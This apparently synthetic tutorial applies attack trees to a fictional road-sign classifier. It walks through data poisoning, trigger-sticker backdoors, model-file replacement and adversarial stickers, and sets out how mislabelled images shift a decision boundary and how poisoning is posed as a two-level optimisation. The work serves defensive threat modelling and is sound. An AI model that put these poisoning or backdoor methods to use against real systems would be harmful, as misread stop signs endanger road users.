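# Attack trees for machine learning systems: how an attacker could cause systematic misclassification

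## What an attack tree is, and where a machine learning system can be attacked

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways an attacker could reach a goal. The goal is at the top, the sub-goals that lead to it are below, and the attacker's individual actions are at the bottom. Security engineers have drawn attack trees since the 1990s for safes, payment cards, voting systems and other targets. The diagram also suits machine learning systems, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Many of these systems are classifiers, which assign a photograph, message or sound to one class from a fixed list. An attacker may want to cause systematic misclassification, in which a classifier's errors recur predictably for a chosen class, input feature or population.

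Drawing an attack tree is one way of doing threat modelling, in which people decide what they are defending against before they choose defences. *Intro to Threat Modeling* (2025), a UNC lecture, defines a threat model as something that identifies a system's threats, its adversaries and the sequences of steps by which they could attack. *Attack Trees* (Gadyatskaya, 2018) distinguishes two approaches. An analyst can start with the system and ask what weaknesses it has, or start with the attacker and ask what that person wants and what steps lead there. Attack trees use the second approach. Without such a method, people tend to list dangers until they run out of ideas. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier illustrates this problem in "Attack Trees", a chapter of his book *Secrets and Lies*, with a band of Californian art thieves who avoided the alarms on doors and windows by cutting through house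 walls with a chainsaw.

### Opening a safe

The standard example of an attack tree comes from a magazine article, Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999), which arranges in a tree the ways someone might open a safe. Schneier's patent on the method, *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures* (1998), contains the same tree with an illustrative cost for every action.

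- Open the safe (OR): $10,000
  - Learn the combination (OR): $20,000
    - Find it written down: $75,000
    - Get it from someone who knows it (OR): $20,000
      - Bribe that person: $60,000
      - Blackmail that person: $100,000
      - Threaten that person: $20,000
      - Eavesdrop (AND): $60,000
        - Listen in on a conversation: $20,000
        - Get someone to say the combination aloud: $40,000
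  - Pick the lock: $30,000
  - Cut the safe open: $10,000
  - Persuade the installer to fit the safe badly: $100,000

The top line is the root goal, the outcome the attacker wants. Nine of the thirteen lines are leaves, which are actions or conditions that the tree does not break down further. The other four are labeled OR or AND, depending on how their children combine. An attacker reaches an OR node when any one of its children succeeds, so picking the lock is enough to open the safe. An AND node requires all its children. For example, eavesdropping works only if the attacker is listening and somebody says the combination aloud.

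To find the cheapest attack, Schneier works upwards from the leaves. An AND node costs the sum of its children, because the attacker has to pay for all of them, so eavesdropping comes to $20,000 plus $40,000. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest child. Getting the combination from someone who knows it therefore costs $20,000, the price of a threat, and since finding it written down costs $75,000, learning the combination also costs $20,000. At the root the attacker compares that figure with $30,000 for picking the lock, $10,000 for cutting and $100,000 for the installer. Cutting wins, and the safe is worth $10,000 of an attacker's money. (Minimum and sum work for cost; probability needs other rules.)

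The cost at the root matters less than how it shifts when something changes. Suppose the owner buys a safe that no tool can cut. The cost at the root rises from $10,000 to only $20,000, because threatening someone is the next cheapest attack. Even if the new safe was very expensive, it adds only $10,000 to what an attacker must spend. The tree has eight minimal attacks, which are sets of leaves that achieve the root goal but would no longer do so if any leaf were removed. Seven of them are single leaves, and the eighth is the pair of leaves under eavesdropping.

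A tree also has to fit a particular attacker. Schneier marks three leaves as needing special equipment: listening in, picking the lock and cutting. In the patent, the cheapest attack without such equipment is the $20,000 threat. In the 1999 article it is a bribe, also at $20,000, and the two versions apparently differ only in that the costs of bribe and threat are swapped. Schneier then asks what would happen if the owner gave the person who knows the combination a pay rise that brought the cost of a bribe to $80,000. The cheapest attack without equipment rises to $60,000, presumably for hired thugs. With the patent's figures the same pay rise would achieve nothing, because the threat would still cost $20,000. The root value is the same in both versions, yet a defence that triples the cost of this kind of attack in one is useless in the other. The choice of defences therefore depends on the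 individual leaf values, including those that never reach the root.

Schneier's trees cannot express order. Later authors added a third kind of node, the SAND node (short for sequential AND), which the attacker reaches only if all its children succeed in a set order. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) gave SAND its first formal foundation. In the paper's example, an attack on a file server, one route uses SAND because the attacker must obtain an ordinary user's rights before exploiting a flaw on the machine to become its administrator. Another route uses AND because it requires two separate flaws, which can be exploited in either order. Order is also implicit in the safe example, since a bad installation helps only someone who returns later to open the safe. The installer leaf could therefore become a SAND node with two children, the bad installation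 and the return visit. Order matters when the analysis includes time, because an attacker can carry out unordered steps in parallel but must finish each step of a sequence before starting the next.

Because no analyst thinks of every attack, Schneier includes leaves labeled "unknown attack" under the OR nodes. The analyst assigns these leaves a low cost after an afternoon's thought, or a high one after a long search that found nothing new. That cost is a guess, and it reflects the analyst's effort more than the safe's security. UNC's lecture lists a false sense of accuracy among the method's drawbacks, along with the time it takes and the fact that a tree is never complete.

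Drawing a tree can still correct people's sense of where the danger lies. Schneier drew one for PGP, a program that encrypts e-mail. Users worried about the length of the encryption key, but the tree showed that breaking the encryption was only one route among many. Recording the victim's keystrokes or reading the screen was far easier, so a longer key protected almost nobody. Schneier also pointed out that one tree can become a branch of another. An analyst who needs to know the cost of getting into a locked room can take the root value from a colleague's tree without studying locks. Such reuse is especially valuable for machine learning, because a large part of any attack tree for a machine learning system consists of stolen passwords and careless administrators, which other people have analysed for decades.

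### Where the method came from

Safety engineers used trees of this shape about thirty years before security engineers did. A fault tree has an accident or a breakdown at its root and traces it through OR and AND gates to the failures of individual parts. Boeing, which applied the technique to the Minuteman intercontinental missile, says Bell Telephone Laboratories conceived it in 1962. Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson and A. Mearns and dates its beginning to 1961. The technique spread from missiles to nuclear power, aerospace and chemical plants, according to IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis*.

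Schneier made attack trees popular, but the record does not quite support his claim in *Attack Trees* that he invented them. He is usually credited with bringing the method into security, but Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013), in *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, trace that step to the threat logic trees that Weiss published in 1991, which already included a procedure for carrying values from the leaves up to the root. They find the name "attack trees" first in a 1998 paper by Salter and colleagues. *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) calls Weiss's formalism exactly the same as Schneier's, and adds that hardly anyone noticed it until Schneier's paper appeared.

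Fault trees and attack trees can use the same diagram, but their numbers need different treatment. A valve fails by chance, at a rate that engineers can measure, whereas an attacker looks for the easiest route and picks a different one when a defence goes up. Schneier treats an accident as an attack by entropy and holds that the analysis can be exactly the same, which is true for the diagram but not for the numbers.

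### The life of a classifier

The example from here on is a fictional road-sign classifier run by a fictional company. The company operates a fleet of vehicles with cameras. Software in each vehicle cuts the road signs out of the camera picture, the classifier names each sign (stop, give way, a speed limit), and the vehicle acts on the result. Some of the training pictures come from the fleet and some from outside contributors who photograph signs and upload them. To build the classifier, the company downloaded a general image model published by another organisation and trained it further on road signs. The company tests each new version on pictures held back from training, then sends it to the vehicles by remote update.

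Data collection is the stage most open to strangers. Every contributor, and anyone who takes over a contributor's account, can add pictures, and the staff who run the upload server can add, alter or delete any picture. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, a Microsoft guide for security reviews, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) tell designers to assume that an attacker has already compromised both the data and its supplier. In one of their examples, a company trains a model on oil-futures data from a well-known website. Attackers break into the website and change the data, and the company has no sign that anything is wrong. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues rank data poisoning as the greatest security threat in machine learning. This is a practitioners' judgement from 2019, not a measurement, and they based it on the lack of standard ways to detect poisoning and on developers'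 reliance on unvetted public data.

The model can learn from a photograph of a stop sign only after someone labels it "stop". In the road-sign system, contributors propose a label with each upload and the company's labellers confirm or correct it, so either group can mislabel a good picture. Marshall and colleagues describe an attack of this sort on malware detection, in which someone submits a legitimate antivirus program as malware and the classifier learns to block it on customers' computers.

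During training, a program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output matches the labels on most of the pictures. The company's engineers control this program and its settings, but much of what it loads comes from elsewhere. The software libraries' maintainers can change the code, and the publisher of the downloaded model chose the starting weights. Companies that rent out training as a service have even more access. Marshall and colleagues give the example of a malicious provider that plants a hidden bypass in a customer's model. In another of their examples, a customer finds a flaw in an open-source component and breaks into the service by uploading training data crafted to exploit it.

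Training produces a file of weights, which is kept in storage. Administrators can overwrite this file, and so can any automated account with write access to the storage or an intruder who has stolen the password of either. Swapping the file takes no knowledge of machine learning, although preparing a useful replacement does. The company tests each version before release, but a file swapped in after the test reaches the vehicles untested unless a check compares it with the tested one.

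At the delivery stage, possible attackers also include the people who run the update server and, if the company signs its updates, those who hold the signing key. If the vehicles do not check a signature, anyone who controls part of the network between server and vehicle can send them a file. Mechanics with access to the on-board computer may be able to load one by hand.

Inference is the stage at which the finished model answers queries, in this case on the road. An outsider can attack at this stage without any access to the company, because the input comes from the street and anybody can reach a road sign. An attacker who gets hold of one of the on-board computers can also show it pictures and record its answers for as long as they like. Marshall and colleagues observe that many attacks begin with legitimate access to a model's query interface, and that a defender may see no suspicious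 traffic if the attacker can probe the model offline. Their examples of harm in the physical world include a self-driving car tricked into ignoring stop signs.

### Four attacks

Each of the four attacks on a classifier enters at one or more of these stages.

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model makes errors. For example, if contributors label enough stop signs as speed limit signs, the model will misread stop signs even when they have no special mark on them.

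A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. For example, a road-sign model with a backdoor might read every stop sign correctly except those with a certain sticker.

In model replacement, the attacker substitutes their own model for the intended one, either by swapping the model file or, when many participants train one model together, by dominating a training round.

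An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make an unmodified model misclassify it. Security researchers use the term "evasion" for attacks that rely on adversarial examples.

These categories are less separate than a tree's branches suggest, because data poisoning is something the attacker does, and a backdoor is one possible result. Contributors can plant a backdoor through the pictures they upload, but so can the publisher of the downloaded model or anyone who replaces the weights file. In this report, "data poisoning" means poisoning without a trigger unless stated otherwise. A backdoor attack is a SAND node because the attacker must plant the backdoor before the vehicles receive the model, then show the trigger to a camera afterwards.

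An attacker can use an account as an image contributor both for poisoning and for planting a backdoor. Getting the account is therefore a shared leaf, an action that several branches use, so those branches do not succeed or fail independently. Schneier's attack tree for a university's payment cards also had a shared step, keeping a card off the list of blocked cards, which appeared in three places. He wrote that branch out once and put an asterisk wherever it recurred. In the road-sign tree, a check on new contributors would make both attacks harder, and an analyst who treated the two branches as separate would undervalue the check.

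## Stating the attacker's goal and making the first split

The four attacks need a common root goal to form a tree, and "systematic misclassification" is too vague because two people could look at the same week of driving and disagree about whether it had happened. The goal has to be checkable against records, so the analyst has to specify which inputs are misclassified, what the classifier outputs instead, how often and for how long this happens, and whether the defender notices.

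The attacker's root goal is to make the road-sign classifier read at least half of the stop signs the fleet passes during one week as speed-limit signs.

### What counts as success

That sentence doesn't specify how to count signs or which errors qualify. Here a sign counts every time a vehicle drives past it, because each pass is a chance of a collision. A sign that vehicles pass 500 times a week therefore counts as much as 500 signs that they pass once. Any speed limit counts as the wrong output, but "give way" does not, since a vehicle that gives way at least slows down and looks for traffic. Signs missed by the software that cuts them out of the camera picture don't count either, because the classifier never receives them. An attack on that software needs its own tree. The company can check whether the attacker has succeeded by comparing the classifier's logged outputs with a map of the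 stop signs on its routes.

The threshold of one half restricts anyone who works with stickers. Let c be the share of passings at which the stop sign carries the attacker's sticker, and let s be the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs that receive the output the attacker wants. If the classifier reads all the other stop signs correctly, the attacker needs

c × s ≥ 0.5

A sticker that works 80% of the time has to be on signs that account for at least 62.5% of passings (0.5 ÷ 0.8). One that works half the time has to be on every stop sign the fleet passes, and one that works less often than that cannot achieve the root goal even if it is on every sign. An attacker who changes the model so that it misclassifies plain stop signs needs no stickers, and c is 1 from the start.

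Changing the goal at the root would change the rest of the tree. If the attacker only wanted one particular stop sign to be misclassified for an hour, one good sticker would be enough, and poisoning would hardly be worth the effort. If the goal were to push accuracy on all signs below 80%, the attacker would have to put stickers on signs of every kind, so changing the model would be far more attractive.

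The root doesn't mention secrecy, but an attack needs some secrecy to last a week. The company can restore the previous model on the vehicles once it knows something is wrong, so the attack lasts that long only if nobody notices or nobody acts. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) points out that users who detect a failure may lose confidence in a system and abandon it, and that an undetected failure can carry even greater risks.

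The root should also come with a starting point. *Is my attack tree correct?* (2017) describes each goal by two conditions, one that holds before the attack and one that holds after, and notes that classical attack trees give only the outcome. For the road-sign tree, the fleet starts with a model that reads stop signs correctly, and the attacker starts as an outsider with no contributor's account and no staff password. An employee who runs the upload server would start with part of the work already done. *Automated generation of attack trees with optimal shape and labelling* (2023) warns against leaving such conditions unstated. Its example tree, for breaking into a server, rests on hidden assumptions about the attacker and the system, so nobody can tell how faithfully it captures the attacks that matter.

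Someone has to decide whether misreading half the stop signs for a week is the right threshold. *Towards Automating the Construction & Maintenance of Attack Trees* (2014) recommends a root describing an event the defender fears, and notes that if the event comes from operations, it is easy to find one person who can discuss the tree. At the road-sign company, that could be the head of fleet operations, who may well object, with reason, that one misread stop sign can kill someone. The threshold marks the point at which failure is clearly systematic, so a company worried about single crashes would draw a second tree with a lower threshold.

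### The standard words for an attacker's goal

Analysts who borrow researchers' terms for an attacker's goals should know where those terms fit badly. Barreno and colleagues sort attacks along three axes. They had in mind spam filters and intrusion detectors, which divide inputs into harmful and harmless.

The influence axis of Barreno and colleagues separates causative attacks, in which the attacker has some control over the training data, from exploratory attacks, which exploit errors the trained model already makes. The security violation axis separates attacks on integrity from attacks on availability. A virus author who wants the detector to let a virus through is attacking integrity, while a merchant who wants it to block traffic to a competitor's web shop is attacking availability. The specificity axis runs from targeted attacks on one input to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class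 of inputs. With two options each, the three axes give eight classes of attack, although Barreno and colleagues add that each axis is really a spectrum.

The road-sign root is somewhere in the middle of the specificity axis, since it concerns every stop sign but no other sign. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call attacks of this intermediate kind subpopulation poisoning in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The attacker picks a group of inputs that share certain features, and the poisoned model fails on the whole group.

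The distinction between integrity and availability is harder to apply. Barreno and colleagues describe integrity attacks as working through false negatives (harmful inputs that the classifier accepts) and availability attacks as usually working through false positives (harmless inputs that it rejects). They left classifiers with more than two classes for future work. A stop sign read as a speed-limit sign is both a missed stop sign and a false speed-limit sign, so the type of error doesn't show whether the attack was on integrity or availability.

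Later definitions are based on how an attack affects the system as a whole. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of ten years of research, defines an integrity violation as one that leaves normal operation intact and an availability violation as one that does not. Vassilev and colleagues say that an integrity violation makes the model produce the predictions the attacker wants, whereas an availability breakdown stops other people from getting timely and reliable service. Under both definitions, the road-sign root is probably an integrity violation, because the classifier still reads all the other signs and answers as fast as before. One could object that a fleet that drives through half its stop signs is not operating normally.

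The choice of label matters mainly because it suggests how easy the attack is to detect. According to Vassilev and colleagues, poisoning that aims at availability usually shows up in standard performance measures because it degrades the model so much, but the road-sign attack might not show up there. Suppose stop signs make up 2% of the company's test pictures. A model that misreads half of them loses one percentage point of overall accuracy, which an engineer could easily put down to chance. The attack is obvious when accuracy is measured on stop signs alone, and the company knows to check this because the root names the inputs.

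"Targeted" has two meanings in this field. Biggio and Roli distinguish attack specificity, which concerns the inputs that are misclassified, from error specificity, which concerns whether the attacker needs one particular wrong class or will accept any. They warn that other researchers cause confusion by using "targeted" for error specificity. The NIST taxonomy uses the word both ways. Its targeted poisoning attacks change the output for a small number of chosen inputs, while in its targeted evasion attacks the attacker chooses the wrong class. An attack meant to make a model classify one chosen stop sign as anything except "stop" is therefore targeted in the first sense and untargeted in the second. It is safer to leave the word out of the root and state the inputs and the wrong output separately.

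### Three candidates for the first split

An analyst could put just four attacks directly under the root, but a real tree grows to dozens of nodes, and the first split determines which attacks a reader sees side by side and which team works on which part. The analyst could split the attacks by the phase in which they happen, the asset they affect, or the access the attacker needs.

von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, built a tool for working from assets. The user names a key asset and the property to protect, such as the confidentiality of the data, and draws the system with symbols from a library. The tool then looks up threats for each asset and life-cycle stage in public catalogues of attacks. The great advantage of this approach is that a company can make a list of its assets and work through it. The list should include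 things the company doesn't own. von der Assen and colleagues want users to draw the data collection behind a pre-trained model even when a supplier carried it out, and the road-sign company did download such a model.

Splitting by asset divides the road-sign attacks unevenly, however. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) uses three attack surfaces: the data, the model and the environment in which the model runs. Poisoning and backdoors count as attacks on data, and so do adversarial examples, because the picture of a roadside sign is data too. Tampering with a stored model counts as an attack on the environment. The paper's examples of attacks on the model extract information from it, and none of them makes a vehicle misread a sign. A tree with this first split would have three of the four attacks in the data branch and none in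 the model branch.

A split by access starts from what a particular person can do. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities. Four are control over the training data, the model, the source code, and the inputs the model receives in use. The fifth is query access, which means sending the model inputs and seeing its answers. The sixth, which they call "label limit", is really a restriction, since it covers attackers who can supply training examples but cannot choose the labels. This split helps in judging how dangerous a contributor or a passer-by could be. Its weakness is that attackers can gain new kinds of access as they go, and some attacks need more than one kind.

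| Attack | By phase | By asset | By access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training | Data | Training data |
| Backdoor | Training, then inference | Data | Training data and inputs |
| Model replacement | Between training and inference | Execution environment | Model |
| Adversarial examples | Inference | Data | Inputs |

The road-sign tree uses the split by phase. Its training-phase branch contains attacks that change the model before it answers queries, including tampering with stored or delivered weights, and its inference-phase branch contains attacks that change only the model's input. This split roughly matches how a company divides its work. The people who collect pictures, train models and release them can act against training-phase attacks, and the people who look after vehicles on the road are the ones likely to see strange stickers. The split also helps the analyst look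 for evidence about a leaf, because most research, as Vassilev and colleagues observe, considers attacks at either the training stage or the deployment stage.

The split does not match team ownership exactly. Adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels, is one of the few defences against such examples that have held up in tests. The training team therefore has to defend against an attack that happens on the road.

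Backdoors fit the split badly because they need an action in each phase. Vassilev and colleagues call them the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. An analyst could put the planting in one branch and the stickers in the other, but would then need an AND node to join them at the top of the tree. *Towards Automating the Construction & Maintenance of Attack Trees* advises placing AND nodes as low as possible, because they make branches depend on each other and make the tree harder to read. The whole backdoor attack therefore goes in the training-phase branch, since it changes the model. Biggio and Roli divide attacks similarly. Their causative attacker can manipulate both training and test data, while their exploratory attacker can manipulate only test data.

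Model replacement is also hard to place in this split. An attacker can swap the model file after training has finished and before any vehicle has used it. The people who could prevent this run the storage and the update server, and may never have trained a model. The definition of the training-phase branch includes stored and delivered weights so that it covers this attack, but a company with a separate release team might prefer a third branch for delivery.

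In the road-sign tree, model extraction belongs below the adversarial-example attack and has no branch of its own. The attacker copies a finished model by sending it queries and recording the answers. This resembles an inference-phase attack, but copying the model does not itself make the company's vehicles misread signs. It is one way to prepare adversarial examples, and Vassilev and colleagues describe it as often a step towards other attacks.

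Finally, the phases overlap, because the company trains a new version while the vehicles are using the old one, and some of the new training pictures come from those vehicles. In the real poisoning incidents that Vassilev and colleagues collected, the attackers prepared their samples after the first release and counted on the model continuing to learn. "Before it answers queries" therefore has to refer to a particular version of the model.

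### The road-sign tree

The tree below has seven different leaves, marked (a) to (g). An asterisk marks a leaf that appears twice.

- For a week, the classifier reads at least half of the stop signs the fleet passes as speed-limit signs (OR)
  - Training-phase branch: change the model (OR)
    - Data poisoning (AND)
      - (a)* Get write access to the training data
      - (b) Mislabelled images pass the checks and shift the model's decision
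    - Backdoor (SAND)
      - Plant the backdoor (AND)
        - (a)* Get write access to the training data
        - (c) Images with the trigger pass the checks and implant a backdoor
      - (d)* Put stickers on enough signs
    - Model replacement (SAND)
      - (e) Gain the ability to publish an update
      - (f) The swapped model passes the release test
  - Inference-phase branch: change the input (OR)
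    - Adversarial examples (SAND)
      - (g) A sticker pattern made on a surrogate model fools the classifier
      - (d)* Put stickers on enough signs

A surrogate model is a model the attacker builds to imitate the company's classifier and prepare an attack on it. An attacker can build one by copying the classifier through queries, but some attackers don't need queries. Vassilev and colleagues cite several papers in which researchers prepared adversarial examples on a group of their own models without querying the target.

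The tree has four minimal attacks: a and b; a, c and d; e and f; g and d. Order matters in three of them: the backdoor, model replacement and adversarial examples. In model replacement, the attacker needs access to the update system before submitting a file. With adversarial examples, the pattern has to exist before anyone can print it. Strictly speaking, data poisoning has an order too, since the attacker needs a way to submit images before they can reach the checks, but an AND node is enough unless the analyst wants to calculate how long the attack takes.

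Leaf f depends on how the company releases its models. If an attacker can swap the file after the release test, and nothing compares the delivered file with the tested one, then f requires no effort from the attacker and e is a complete attack by itself. An analyst would have to ask the release team whether this is the case before accepting the tree.

Leaves a and d each serve two attacks, so a written list has to repeat them. A drawing could show each leaf once, with a line to both parents. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024) allows for this by defining an attack tree as a rooted directed acyclic graph, a network in which lines run downwards from a single root, never form a loop, and may meet again at a shared node.

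If the company revokes an attacker's write access to the training data, it blocks data poisoning and the backdoor, leaving model replacement and adversarial examples. If road crews remove strange stickers quickly enough to defeat leaf d, they block the backdoor and adversarial examples, leaving data poisoning and model replacement.

The two attacks do not fully share the sticker work. A backdoor needs a sticker that shows the trigger, while an adversarial example needs one with a pattern worked out on the surrogate, and the two may look nothing alike. Both attacks involve going from sign to sign and risking getting caught. Leaf d covers only that part, and the design of the sticker belongs to c or g. The design also affects the success rate s, and therefore how many signs are enough. The analyst should therefore fix a success rate before estimating the effort of leaf d, and may need different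 estimates for the two attacks.

The tree leaves out many attacks. One quick way to find gaps is to check it against the six attacker capabilities in the NIST taxonomy, which the first split does not use. Control of training data corresponds to leaf a, control of the model to e, and control of inputs to d. Query access can help with g, and a limit on labels makes b and c harder. Control of source code has no leaf, so the tree omits an attacker who tampers with the training program or its libraries. It also omits the publisher of the downloaded image model, who could have planted a backdoor in the starting weights. The inference-phase branch has only one attack under its OR node, although Breier and colleagues mention simpler ways to interfere with a camera, such as changing a lens filter. The analyst can add each of these as another child of an OR node without redrawing the rest of the tree.

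*Is my attack tree correct?* distinguishes children that cover less than their parent's goal, because an attack is missing, from children that cover more, because they include an attack that would not work. The road-sign tree covers less, because there are other ways to reach the root. It would also cover more if leaf d read "put stickers on some signs", since an attacker could then complete every leaf of the backdoor attack and still affect only a tenth of the passings. The word "enough" in leaf d prevents this by tying the leaf to the threshold in the root. Likewise, the images in leaf b must shift the decision far enough for the model to misread half the stop signs.

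### When to stop breaking down the tree

Every leaf could be split further. An attacker who puts up stickers has to buy vinyl, choose junctions and avoid cameras, but analysts would not want a separate leaf for each step. *Model the System from Adversary Viewpoint* (2014) ends a branch at conditions that the adversary is capable of meeting. By that rule, leaf d is finished, because anyone with a stepladder can put a sticker on a sign. Leaf e needs further splitting, because an outsider would have to steal a password or a signing key before publishing an update.

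As a practical rule, a defender can stop splitting a leaf when one team can put a value on it and splitting it further would not change the company's choice of defence. Under this rule, leaf e can stay whole if the people who run the update server already have an attack tree for it.

Leaf d also passes. Dividing it into one child for every stop sign would not change the defences, which are the same at every junction, and would make the tree harder to build. *Attack Tree Generation via Process Mining* (2024) describes a k-out-of-n node, which the attacker achieves by completing k of its n children. Such a node would express "stickers on enough signs" exactly only if vehicles passed every sign equally often. They do not, so the analyst would also have to give each sign a weight.

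Leaves b and c each combine two conditions, that the images pass the checks and that they have the desired effect on the model, because the two depend on each other. An attacker who submits more bad images is more likely to change the model but also more likely to be caught by the checks. Vassilev and colleagues report a trade-off of this kind for backdoors, where cleaning the training data works better against attackers who control a large share of it than against stealthy ones. An estimate of one condition is therefore of little use without the other, and separate leaves would make it easy to treat them as independent.

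Leaf a fails the test. An outsider could open a contributor account, take over an existing one, break into the upload server or bribe a member of staff. Different teams handle these threats, and vetting new contributors does not protect the server. A real company should therefore turn leaf a into an OR node with these four routes as its children. All four would be shared leaves, because data poisoning and the backdoor both depend on the node above them.

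## Data poisoning: corrupting what the model learns from

A classifier divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each class, and the border between two regions is a decision boundary. Training puts the boundary where it best separates the labelled examples, so anyone who changes the examples or their labels can move it. Data poisoning works only by moving the boundary in this way, and the attacker does not alter the model directly or the signs on the road.

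### How wrong labels move the boundary

A toy classifier tells stop signs from speed-limit signs by one measurement, the percentage of the sign's surface that is red. Its training set contains four stop signs that are 52, 56, 82 and 90 percent red, and four speed-limit signs that are 15, 25, 35 and 45 percent red. The classifier averages each class and puts the boundary halfway between the two averages. An attacker then relabels two of the stop signs as speed-limit signs.

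| Stop signs relabelled | "Stop" average | "Speed limit" average | Boundary | Stop signs misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 50 | 0 of 4 |
| 82 and 90 | 54 | 48.7 | 51.3 | 0 of 4 |
| 52 and 56 | 86 | 38 | 62 | 2 of 4 |

Both attacks corrupt a quarter of the labels, but only relabelling the two least red stop signs, 52 and 56, makes the classifier misread half the stop signs. This raises both class averages, so the boundary midway between them rises too. Relabelling the two reddest signs lowers one average and raises the other, so the boundary barely moves.

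Flipping labels at random is therefore a weak attack. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) randomly flipped 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels in two sets of 8,000 small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. With 20% of the digit labels wrong, a simple linear classifier lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points on either set. Khan and Abusaqer did not test neural networks, which most image classifiers use. A neural network's boundary can bend much more than the toy classifier's, so poisoned examples may change how it classifies stop signs without affecting other signs.

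### Poisoning as a two-level problem

To find the best poison, an attacker has to solve one optimisation problem inside another. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, set out the problem for a single image that the attacker wants the model to misread. For an attacker who adds examples to the training set, it is:

minimise over P: ℓ((x, y′), w*)

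where w* minimises ℓ(D ∪ P, w) over all w

- D is the company's clean training data, P is the set of poisoned examples, and D ∪ P is the two together.
- w stands for the model's weights, and w* for the weights that training arrives at.
- ℓ is the loss, a number that is large when the model's output disagrees with the label.
- x is the image to be misread, and y′ is the wrong class the attacker wants for it.

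The lower line is the company's ordinary training, which fits the weights to whatever data it receives. In the upper line, the attacker chooses P so that this training produces a model that confidently gives x the wrong class. The attacker also has a limit on how much data they can poison, usually a maximum share of the training data, which Xu and colleagues set at 1%.

*Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) credits the two-level formulation to Mei and Zhu in 2015, three years after Biggio and colleagues published some of the earliest formal work on poisoning. The problem is hard to solve exactly because P affects the result only through w*, so testing one choice of P properly means training a model on it. Practical attacks therefore rely on approximations. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, lists the amount of computation required among the field's open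 problems. The formula also assumes that the attacker knows D and how the company trains its model. Xu and colleagues give their attacker this white-box knowledge and note that attacks prepared on surrogate models do far worse.

The root goal of the road-sign tree concerns a week of stop signs, which we can call S, so the upper line becomes:

minimise over P: the average of ℓ((x, speed limit), w*) over all x in S

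One set of poisoned examples now has to work on thousands of pictures, taken from different distances and in different weather.

### Which kind of poisoning reaches the root goal

The root goal, systematic misclassification, falls between indiscriminate poisoning, which lowers overall accuracy, and targeted poisoning, which causes errors on a few chosen inputs.

Indiscriminate poisoning can severely reduce a model's accuracy if the attacker controls all the training data. Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025), in *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, added a faint pattern to each training picture of German road signs, with a different pattern for each class. The model learned the patterns instead of the signs, so its accuracy on clean pictures, which have no pattern, fell from 99.90% to 10.6%. But when they poisoned only 95% of the training pictures, accuracy stayed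 above 90%, so an attacker using this method would have to alter nearly the whole training set.

Other indiscriminate attacks need far less data. In *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), adding 200 specially constructed samples to a set of handwritten digits could leave accuracy 10% lower after five passes through the data. A company would probably notice a loss of that size in its release test, and an indiscriminate attack does not specifically cause the model to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs.

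Targeted poisoning is harder to notice and often works, at least for an attacker with white-box knowledge. Xu and colleagues tried eight times to move each of 100 aeroplane pictures into each of nine other classes. The average success rate was 78.94%, but it varied widely. Every attempt succeeded for 58.67% of the combinations of picture and class, while fewer than 40% of attempts succeeded for 17.44% of them. Pictures that a clean model classified correctly throughout training were the hardest to poison. For some wrong classes, the success rate on these pictures was only 47.28%, compared with 93.83% on pictures whose classification changed during clean training. Stop signs are designed to be unmistakable, so most pictures of them are probably hard to poison. The company can check this without carrying out an attack, by training clean models several times and recording which stop-sign pictures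 change class during training.

Each of these attacks, however, targeted one exact picture, and a vehicle never takes the same picture of a stop sign twice. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* criticises experiments that assume the attacker knows the test image in advance. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) makes the same criticism and proposes attacks on a whole group of inputs, which the root goal requires.

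The number of poisoned pictures matters relative to the size of the group they target. Suppose the company has 200,000 training pictures, of which 4,000 show stop signs. If an attacker adds 4,000 stop signs labelled as speed limits, the poisoned pictures make up less than 2% of the enlarged training set but half of its stop-sign pictures. Whether the trained model would misread half the stop signs on the road depends on the model and the pictures, but the attack is large enough that it could plausibly work.

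### The branch in more detail

The first version of the road-sign tree assumed that the company would train on the attacker's images. The version below makes that a separate leaf, (h), and splits leaf (a) into routes. Two of the routes assume that the company has added new data sources: a public dataset of image URLs, and a button that lets drivers correct a misread sign.

- Data poisoning (AND)
  - (a)* Get write access to the training data (OR)
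    - Upload pictures through contributor accounts
    - Break into the upload server
    - Bribe or become a labelling contractor
    - Buy an expired web domain that supplies pictures
    - Send false corrections as a driver
  - (b) Mislabelled images pass the checks and shift the model's decision
  - (h)* The images are in the data for a retraining run

Like (a), the new leaf (h) also serves the backdoor attack when the attacker plants the backdoor through training data.

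The routes give an attacker control over different things. A contributor supplies the picture and proposes a label. A labelling contractor can change only the label, and the owner of a web domain can usually change only the picture. A false correction puts a wrong label on a picture that the vehicle took. The company therefore needs different checks for each route. Its labellers can correct a contributor's false label, but this check fails if the dishonest person is a labeller. Sending some of the same pictures to a second labelling firm would reveal a contractor whose labels often differ from everyone else's.

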